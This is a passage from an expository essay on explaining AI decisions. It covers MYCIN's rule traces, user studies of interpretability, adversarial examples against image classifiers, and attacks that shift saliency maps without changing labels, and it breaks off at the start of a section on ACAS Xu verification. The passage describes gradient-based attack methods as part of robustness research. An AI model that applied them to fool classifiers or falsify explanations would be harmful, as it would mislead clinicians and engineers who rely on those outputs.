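### Conditions with different jobs

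MYCIN also printed all the conditions of a rule in the same way, although they served different purposes. One rule has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause, it is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the rule gives weak evidence for two bacteria. According to Clancey, the medical connection is between alcoholism and the bacteria. The first three conditions set the context and control the order in which the program pursues its goals. The age condition only keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

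A reader could easily take the list to mean that being an adult makes these bacteria more likely. Redundant tests in a tree path can cause a similar mistake, but the dropping procedure for trees would not prevent it here. The procedure would keep the age condition, because the rule no longer applies to every case if the patient's age can vary. A reader can see that the condition is only a filter by knowing about children and alcohol, but the rule does not contain that knowledge.

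Another rule uses age as evidence. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is between 15 and 55, and some further conditions hold, the cause may be Neisseria. Clancey describes a session in which a student suggested Neisseria for a 34-year-old patient and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for that conclusion, because MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions. The student's answer was sensible, but the tutor could not distinguish this rule, where age is evidence, from the rule about alcoholism, where age is only a filter.

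The order of the conditions caused similar trouble. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because its developers had arranged the conditions from general categories to specific ones. The program could not explain this plan, which was represented only by the order of the conditions. The order of the rules for a goal, however, had no significance. MYCIN tried them in the order in which someone had typed them in, so its questions jumped about. In one consultation it asked about alcohol and then, four questions later, about the removal of the patient's spleen. Both questions concerned the same bacterium, but the three between them concerned others. The trace did not distinguish the planned order from the accidental one, so a student could not tell which to imitate.

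Clancey calls the plan for ordering the work "strategy" and the reason behind a rule "support". A third kind of missing knowledge, "structure", consists of the categories that connect rules to each other. For example, MYCIN's rules did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, compares kinds of explanation using a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A trace shows that the engine spluttered and that a spluttering engine suggests a faulty filter. A strategic explanation adds that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

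Clancey and his colleagues later rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the diagnostic strategy written out separately from the medical facts. In Southwick's example, when a user asks why it matters whether a patient has recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN can answer that it is looking into the past medical history to round out the diagnostic information. That answer is less detailed than a chain of rules, but a student can apply it to other patients.

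### Ninety rules to choose from

The tetracycline rule would be hard to understand even if it were MYCIN's only rule, and the number of rules was a separate difficulty. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, Clancey puts the total at about 450, of which about 90 (20%) typically contributed to the conclusions in a case. Hundreds of others failed because the patient did not meet their conditions. A student using WHY and HOW had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover all the reasoning. GUIDON was meant to spare the student this work, but for many goals there were too many rules to discuss, and MYCIN's record did not show which ones were worth discussing.

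A good teacher leaves out some rules and explains others in more general terms. One MYCIN rule divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and, for each range, lists the strength of the evidence for or against several types of meningitis. An expert told Clancey that a level below 40 suggested a viral infection, and one above 100 suggested a bacterial or fungal infection or tuberculosis. Asked for something more general, the expert linked low protein to short illnesses and high protein to severe or long ones, and finally explained that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. The program needs the table to weigh the evidence. The expert's version omits most of the numbers, but a student can remember it and use it to understand why the values in the table rise and fall.

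### What readers manage in experiments

Clancey's cases do not show how much each of these burdens affects a reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured some of these effects directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any answer. Each participant saw rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew.

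In three separate tasks, participants worked out what the rules recommended for an alien, checked a recommendation that someone else had made, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's conclusion, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules defined under a name in some questions and spelled out where it was needed in others.

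| Change to the explanation | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line (tested with 2, 5 and 10 lines) | about 1 second longer |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more new concept (tested with 1, 3 and 5) | about 6 seconds longer |
| Concepts defined by name, not spelled out | 8 to 13 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of the conditions | no significant effect |

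The times come from correct answers only. After correction for the number of statistical tests, extra lines had a significant effect on times in only one of the two settings, while new concepts had a significant effect in both. Going from two lines to ten slowed people by about eight seconds, but none of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy.

This supports the complaint about length less than one might expect. The evidence is also limited, because a MYCIN case involved some ninety successful rules and a forest's trace can contain hundreds of tests, far more than ten lines. More than half of the recruits were also excluded, many apparently because they were rushing through for the payment, and those who remained had already shown that they could follow such rules.

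The type of question mattered more. In the experiments on length, judging the effect of a change took participants 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth to a quarter as high. They had the complete rules and only one fact changed, but they had to work through the rules for both versions of the alien. People given a complete trace may therefore struggle to predict how a system responds to small changes, even when it has only a few rules.

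Clancey wanted to add medical concepts between MYCIN's conditions and conclusions. The difficulty people had with new concepts in the experiment does not necessarily count against his proposal, because his concepts were meant to connect with what a reader already knew, while those in the experiment were new to everybody. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made rules quicker to apply.

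Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can also catch a model's mistakes. Participants used models that predicted housing prices from either few or many features, and they saw either how the model worked or only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, which the researchers suggest was due to information overload. Being able to reproduce a calculation did not help people notice that its result was unreasonable.

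Some findings favour longer explanations. Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza and colleagues, who found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. They also cite Bussone and colleagues, who studied programs that advise clinicians. Very detailed explanations made users trust the advice more but also rely on it too much, while short or absent explanations reduced both trust and over-reliance. Shorter explanations are not always better, and people's confidence in a long explanation is poor evidence that they have understood it.

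Recent work on sufficient reasons still treats their length as a central problem. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological findings that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Four features with three possible values each have 81 combinations, and eight have 6,561. Koriche and Bounia therefore fix a maximum number of features and search for those that best predict the label across all inputs. This guarantees a short explanation, but two people who match on the chosen features may still get different labels.

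The limit of four or five applies to variables that a reader has to combine mentally. A person can check one at a time whether an applicant meets 16 listed conditions, much as the participants in the alien experiments could scan ten lines. It is harder to understand how the 16 conditions work together across different applicants, which is the task Koriche and Bounia have in mind.

### Why a list of paths fails a reader

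A list of paths can be too long to work through, fail to show which of its contents matter, or omit the reason a rule holds. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. The tetracycline rule is a single line with one condition, so shortening or highlighting it would not help a reader understand it. The rule about alcoholism is also short, but the reader needs to know which condition provides the medical evidence. Adding a full medical justification to each of the ninety rules in a typical case would make the list even longer.

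The evidence for the three faults is uneven. The controlled experiments mainly concern length and complexity, and they found that extra lines hindered people only slightly at the sizes tested. The evidence for the other two comes largely from Clancey's close study of one program, though his examples are easy to check, since anyone who reads the tetracycline rule can see that the reason is missing.

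### Audit and understanding

An audit checks what a system did against a stated standard. The length of a trace hardly matters for this, because experts and software can search it. An auditor may want to know whether the program applied Rule 37, whether the patient met its conditions, or whether any rule used the patient's age. Understanding a system requires more than an audit, because a person who understands it can predict what it will do with other inputs and judge when its rules should not be followed.

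MYCIN's history supports the objection. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the WHY command grew out of a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. Medical experts and programmers who built such systems continued to find the explanations valuable for locating faults. Software could also do much of the searching. Scott and colleagues describe routines that find every rule that can conclude that an organism is Neisseria. A specific question like this determines what to select from the record, so the record's length matters little.

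A search cannot supply a missing reason, however. An auditor can check that the program followed its rules without knowing why they hold, but may need to know why to check that its advice was right for a particular patient. Clancey recalls an outbreak of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds carried the organism to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it infected people who had not travelled to the valley. A program with a rule about travel could have applied it correctly to these patients and still missed the disease, and its trace would have shown no error. A doctor who knew how the infection spreads could have worked out what had happened.

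Repairing a system often also requires knowing the reasons behind its rules. Clancey's team needed many hours with the original authors to work out what individual conditions were for when turning MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN's. He argues that a physician new to MYCIN could hardly revise the table of protein levels without first learning why it was correct.

An auditor must also know what to look for. The participants who saw the workings of the housing model had every number they needed to find its mistake, but nobody had told them where to look. Southwick warns that an explanation may satisfy users with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it, and proposes judging explanations by whether people can act on a conclusion or refute it. Clancey had come to a similar view by 1993. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge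 them to find patients for whom it failed and explain why. The trace could show the students which rules had led to the wrong answer, but they would need their own medical knowledge to work out why those rules did not fit the patient.

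## An image classifier: invisible changes that alter the label or the explanation

Whereas MYCIN's rules used words that doctors knew, such as "meningitis" and "Gram stain", an image classifier works from numbers that mean very little individually. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Changing all of them by an amount too small to see can make a classifier give the photograph a different label. Such changes can also alter the explanation that comes with the label while leaving the label the same.

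### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by adjusting all the pixels at once to reduce a combined penalty for the size of the change and for missing the chosen label. For every picture they tried, in every network, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a brightness value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

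Random changes did far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero if the program had computed them for that network. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

Some pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The changes computed for one network, at their original size, fooled the other only 6% to 8% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes to about 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 43% in one direction and 27% in the other, while random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images. The two networks shared no training images, so the quirks of a particular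 training set cannot fully explain the errors.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely rare but close to almost every picture, much as there is a fraction close to every point on a number line. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such examples occur. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights could magnify a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. Real changes may grow far less than that, but the product is too large to guarantee that tiny changes can't matter, as a small one would have.

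### Why aligned changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from a classifier that only computes a weighted sum and chooses the label by whether that sum is above or below zero. Suppose the classifier has one weight for each of the 150,528 brightness values, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, in roughly equal numbers. Now suppose every brightness value changes by 1/255, a single step.

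If each change has the same sign as its weight, every contribution pushes the score up, and the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388:

388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both changes are equally invisible, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far.

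If the typical brightness is 0.5 and the picture has no special relation to the signs of the weights, the score is typically about 388 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.9. An attacker can reverse its sign by changing only a third of the values by one step each. Random changes would typically have to be about 127 steps, half the full range of brightness, to move the score as much.

Tests with random noise therefore miss the problem. A million random patterns of one-step changes to this classifier's input would probably never move the score by more than 0.08, so a tester might conclude that the classifier was stable. Training with random noise fails for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues added noise to the training images of an MNIST network, the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as without the noise.

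Their attack treats the network as a single weighted sum, although it isn't one. It computes the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes with the brightness of each pixel, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. This takes one calculation instead of a long search. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can see changes of this size but can still read the digits easily.

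### Are networks too close to straight lines?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Designers choose units such as ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easy to train. Two results supported this conclusion, in addition to the success of the one-step attack. When they moved a picture steadily in the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny pockets. And when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, a change aligned with one set of weights will be roughly aligned with the others.

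To test the assumption, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote a program that finds every point where a ReLU network's path (its pattern of active units) changes along the straight line between two pictures. Taken literally, the assumption implies that the path stays the same between a picture and its adversarial version, but the line between them crossed many linear pieces, each with its own path. On one of the two image collections, ordinary networks had a median of 36% more pieces per unit of distance in the attack direction than in a random direction. These crossings would hardly matter if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The average error was over 250%, where zero would mean the slope never changed.

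These measurements refute the literal version of the linear account, but the attack works under much weaker conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a step raises the error as long as its direction agrees with the gradient on balance, and tens of thousands of small contributions can still add up when many of them are wrong. Another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's findings is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary ones, so they were more linear. One possible explanation is that robust networks are safer because their slopes are gentle, and a gentle slope is as linear as a steep one.

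### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The sum explains how small changes could have a large effect, but not why training would produce weights that allow this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the weights pick up real information. A pattern that a network can compute from the pixels is useful if its value correlates with the correct label on average. It is robust if it remains useful even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful pattern, whether or not it is robust.

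A pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose measurement A averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a typical spread of 0.01 around each average, while measurement B averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a spread of 1. A alone identifies about 98% of animals correctly and B alone about 84%, so the most accurate classifier relies mainly on A. But an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.04 can make a typical cat look like a typical dog on A, while barely changing B. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data. In that setting, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances people use to judge whether two inputs are similar and the distances over which the data vary.

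Their main experiment used a training set that looks almost completely mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the target labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. The new network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Except where the random target happened to match the true label, every picture it trained on would look mislabelled to a person, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

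One objection is that the alterations could also have carried traces of visible patterns, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh did find a small effect of this kind. In a second version of the experiment, which addresses this objection, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class a fixed wrong target, so that all dogs were labelled "cats", for example. Learning from visible patterns would then lead the network to call dogs cats and lower its test score, but it still got 43.7% right.

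The experiments establish that invisible, useful patterns exist and that networks use them, but they do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the word "useful", arguing that if the invisible patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The line between visible and invisible patterns may also be less sharp than the experiments suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile patterns that are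 artefacts of a data set from those entangled with robust patterns, and argues that the entangled kind may be easier to interpret than the speckled look of an attack suggests.

### What holds for random weights

Networks can have adversarial examples even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove this for convolutional networks with random weights in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Convolutional networks apply the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. For any fixed input within a bounded range, one step along the gradient changes the label with at least 95% probability.

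If most values in the input are not close to zero, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For a picture with 150,528 values, this is 1/388 of the picture's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. The weighted sum above gives the same fraction. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the smallest possible distance, since even a classifier with a single random weight vector requires a change of that order.

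The core of the proof is short. With high probability, three things are true of a random network:

- The score at the input is at most some number a above or below zero.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C, so the score has a definite slope.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 throughout that distance. If the score is positive, following the slope downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the score drops below zero and the label flips. A single straight step is also enough, though proving this takes a further argument.

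The theorem requires a constant number of layers, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU but allows rounded versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that ReLU networks behave the same way, and earlier work had proved similar results for fully connected ReLU networks. A larger limitation is that the theorem covers networks with random weights, which nobody uses. Training could in principle move the boundary away from real pictures, and the photographs that Yang and colleagues measured are far enough apart to allow it. Still, the proof shows that useful patterns in the data cannot be the only source of sensitivity, because a random network has not learned any.

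### Crowded internal features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store information. Researchers often treat each internal feature as a direction in a layer's activity space. A layer of 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A feature that is present then slightly activates the others. When few features are present at once, this interference stays small, and the network can learn to suppress it.

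An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 internal features in 20 units, and the target feature has an overlap of 0.2 with each of the other 99. With this many features in so few units, the overlaps cannot all be much smaller than that. If the attacker changes each of the 99 by 0.05 so that the effects add up, the target changes by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, almost as much as if it had gone from absent to fully present. The attack can continue at the next layer, which receives the disturbed features as its input. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes look like noise because they act on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

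Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small artificial networks and found that superposition and vulnerability to attack affect each other. They trained the networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, because a network gains more from overlapping rare features. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. When the researchers instead trained such networks on attacked inputs, superposition fell, and the average interference between features was about half that of networks without this training.

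Gorton and Lewis tested whether robust training reduces superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They could not test whether reducing superposition makes ResNet18 more robust, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they took versions of ResNet18 that had received different amounts of robust training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few internal features at a time, and it should do worse when there is more superposition. The autoencoders did better on the more robust versions, so robust training seems to reduce superposition in ResNet18.

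They also counted how many internal features were active. In the last group of layers, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as the account predicts. The one-step attack raised it only to 128, which suggests that an attack does not always need to activate many extra features there.

### Where the accounts agree

These accounts are largely compatible because they explain different things. High dimension allows tiny changes to add up. Near-linearity explains how an attacker can find the right combination of changes in one step. The third condition in Daniely and Mehalel's proof, that the gradient's direction barely changes nearby, is a version of near-linearity. Invisible patterns explain why training would give weight to fragile directions and why separately trained networks share them. Superposition explains how one layer could combine many weak signals into a strong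 one. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to reinterpret the mislabelled training set. They argue that a new network learns something from the invisible changes because these contain interfering combinations of internal features that are themselves useful.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If invisible patterns are the main cause, removing them from the training data should help. Ilyas and colleagues got a fairly robust network this way, by ordinary training on pictures rebuilt to keep only what a robust network uses. If superposition is the main cause, robustness requires storing fewer internal features or using a larger network. The ResNet18 test doesn't show which is the main cause, because a network that stops using fragile patterns also has fewer internal features to store, which would by itself reduce superposition.

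### What robust training achieves and costs

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps generating adversarial examples against the current version of the network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly. When the network failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

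Stronger attacks and harder pictures have made the results more modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of four methods. The table gives the most robust network in each test, then the average accuracy robust networks lose compared with ordinary networks of identical design.

| Pictures and largest change allowed | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered | Average loss, same design |
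|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

Robust training thus gives real protection, since the attack by Szegedy and colleagues reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. But the best robust CIFAR-10 network still loses 18 points of accuracy under changes of at most eight brightness steps, and it makes many more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary network. The newest robust networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, and the accuracies of the ordinary ones come from published results that Bunzel did not rerun, so differences of a point or two mean little. Accuracy under attack is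 also only an upper limit, because a better attack might find more failures, and only a formal proof can rule them out.

Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cite work in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as networks and data sets grew, partly because some of the altered pictures fooled people too. They tested 36 networks themselves, using changes that people can see, such as masks, blur and artistic styles. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points on average, and a network ten times larger lowered it by about 13.

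The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures need not be permanent. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training finds this classifier, but ordinary training finds a different one that is equally accurate but fragile. This example and the wide gaps between real photographs of different classes suggest that the loss is due more to current methods and the amount of data available than to a fundamental limit.

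### Changing the explanation and keeping the label

People often explain a network's label for a picture with a heat map, an attribution that colours each pixel by its importance. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the winning label's score, so a pixel is important if a small change in its brightness would change the score a lot. The program takes the absolute value of each pixel's gradient and divides it by the sum over all pixels, so that the importances add up to 1.

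In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that would alter the heat map as much as possible without changing the network's label. No brightness value could move by more than a set limit. One version of this attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of gravity, and a third increased the importance of a region the attacker chose. In one example, the network correctly labelled a picture "trailer truck" before and after the change, but the heat map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

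They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet pictures with three kinds of map: the simple gradient; integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a line from a reference image to the picture; and DeepLIFT, which also compares the picture with a reference and passes contributions backwards through the network. They measured how well the ranking of all the pixels matched before and after each picture was changed, and how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Random changes of eight brightness steps reduced this overlap to less than 30% on average for all three kinds of map. The deliberate attacks lowered both measures much further. Integrated gradients were the most robust of the three.

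The overlap figure makes the maps seem less stable under random changes than they are, because importance can shift from one pixel to its neighbour without altering what a person sees. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Random disturbances such as camera noise are therefore unlikely to direct a doctor to the wrong part of a scan, but deliberate manipulation might.

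Explanations that use examples are also vulnerable. Influence functions estimate which training pictures contributed most to a decision. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential pictures, on average, stayed in the top five after a deliberate change of eight steps. In one case, the network's confidence that the picture showed a sunflower increased, while the most influential training pictures changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

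### How the map can move while the score stands still

An invented network with two input pixels shows how this happens. Its score is the brightness of the brighter pixel, which it can compute with one ReLU unit as A + max(0, B − A). If A is 0.50 and B is 0.49, only A affects the score, so the heat map puts all the importance on A. If B rises to 0.51, all the importance moves to B, although the score changes by just 0.01.

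The gradient has turned by a right angle because the input crossed from one linear piece to another. The simple heat map shows the gradient, so it jumps at such a crossing even though the score does not. In networks with smooth units, the gradient turns gradually, and it turns faster where the score curves more sharply. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the turn by multiplying the change in the input by the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. If the score is a single weighted sum of the pixels, the Hessian is zero and the heat map is the same for every image.

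The problem is worse in high dimensions, as it is for labels, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large turn in the gradient. The direction that turns the gradient fastest can be quite different from the one that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and describe them as orthogonal (at right angles). An attacker can therefore change the map a lot with little effect on the score.

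Real networks have many crossings. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the straight line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test picture. On average, the line passed through about 2,600 linear pieces in the smallest of three networks and 14,000 in the largest, and the network follows a different path on each piece. A complete list of the slopes along one such line in the largest network would contain about 43 million numbers. The list would describe exactly how the score rises from the black image to the picture, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

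Integrated gradients reduce such a list to one number per brightness value. Programs usually estimate the average from a sample of points on the line. With the recommended number of points, Sotoudeh and Thakur found errors of 25% to 45% compared with the exact result. A better averaging method needed fewer points to get within 5%. Until then, some users had been reading maps that were inaccurate even for pictures nobody had tampered with.

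### Is an unstable map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability their attack exposes to the network rather than to the gradient maps. A gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one input, both before and after the change, so if the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity differs too. The two-pixel example supports this view, because each map there is perfectly accurate. A map that hid this difference would mislead an engineer who wants to know where a network is fragile.

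Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) use a different standard in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, where an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. They found that popular methods did poorly by this standard, and they warn that a single map may give a false sense of understanding. Their standard suits a reader who wants to generalise. A doctor who sees one region of a tissue sample highlighted may look for the same sign in other patients, or use the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an almost identical image would have highlighted another region, the map is not a good basis for doing either.

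The disagreement is about what the map is for. An exact gradient map accurately measures the gradient at one point, but when it is given as the reason for the label, it can mislead a reader who assumes it also applies to similar inputs. A decision-tree path with redundant tests can mislead in much the same way.

Ilyas and colleagues raise a further problem that better maps cannot solve. If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, an accurate map of what it uses will look like noise, so any map that makes sense to people must leave some of those patterns out. Many methods produce tidy maps by assuming what an explanation should look like, which may hide information the network uses. An adversarial example has the form of a counterfactual explanation, since it identifies a small change that would have altered the label, but it is no easier to understand than an accurate map.

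### Steadier maps

Requiring a map to hold for a whole neighbourhood of pictures can make it steadier. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) proves that as the neighbourhood grows, the map has to shrink to the few pixels whose role stays the same across those pictures, and that a map with fewer pixels preserves less of what the network needs to classify them correctly.

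The alternative is to change the network. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training methods that limit how sharply the score can curve. Adversarial training already seems to have some of this effect, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces in robust networks. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that it also made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret, and Ilyas and colleagues prove for their bell-shaped clouds that it can turn the gradient towards the direction that separates the two classes. None of these studies directly measured how far an attacker could still move the heat map of a robust network. A hospital that chose such a network for its explanations would also have to accept more labelling errors, about one extra in every twelve scans if the average loss of accuracy on ImageNet carried over to medical scans.

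## A collision-avoidance network for drones: checking every path without explaining any

ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft, uses neural networks with only five inputs each. A network that classifies photographs has far too many inputs for anyone to check every possible picture, but researchers have proved facts about the ACAS Xu networks that hold for every input in a given range. Such a proof has to account for every path an input in that range could take through the network, so ACAS Xu is a good case for asking how much a complete check of the paths explains.

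### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its original version looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers computed the table from a mathematical model of encounters, aiming to prevent collisions without unnecessary alerts. They worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for the table, so they trained neural networks to imitate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype with 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

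Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction, and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine values). The network computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn. The others are weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs, or 300 in total.

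The scores change continuously, but the advisory switches abruptly wherever the two lowest scores tie, as the lender's decision did. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that no number of tests can rule out a bad advisory between the tested points.

### A formula for every pattern

An invented network with one input and two ReLUs shows how a proof can cover the points in between. It computes the score for "clear of conflict" from the distance d to the intruder, in kilometres:

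score = max(0, 10 − d) + 2 × max(0, 4 − d)

A high score counts against the advisory, so the score should rise as the intruder gets closer.

| Distance | First unit | Second unit | Score | Rise per kilometre closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10 km | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 km | active | inactive | 10 − d | 1 |
| less than 4 km | active | active | 18 − 3d | 3 |

Each row of the table is one path with its own linear formula, and the inputs that follow that path form its region. At 4 km the formulas on both sides give a score of 6, but the slope triples. A fourth pattern, with only the second unit active, has no region because no intruder can be both more than 10 km and less than 4 km away.

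In an ACAS Xu network, each region is a flat-sided block in five dimensions. It has five formulas, one per advisory, each with five weights and a constant, so describing what the network does there takes 30 numbers.

### How many regions there really are

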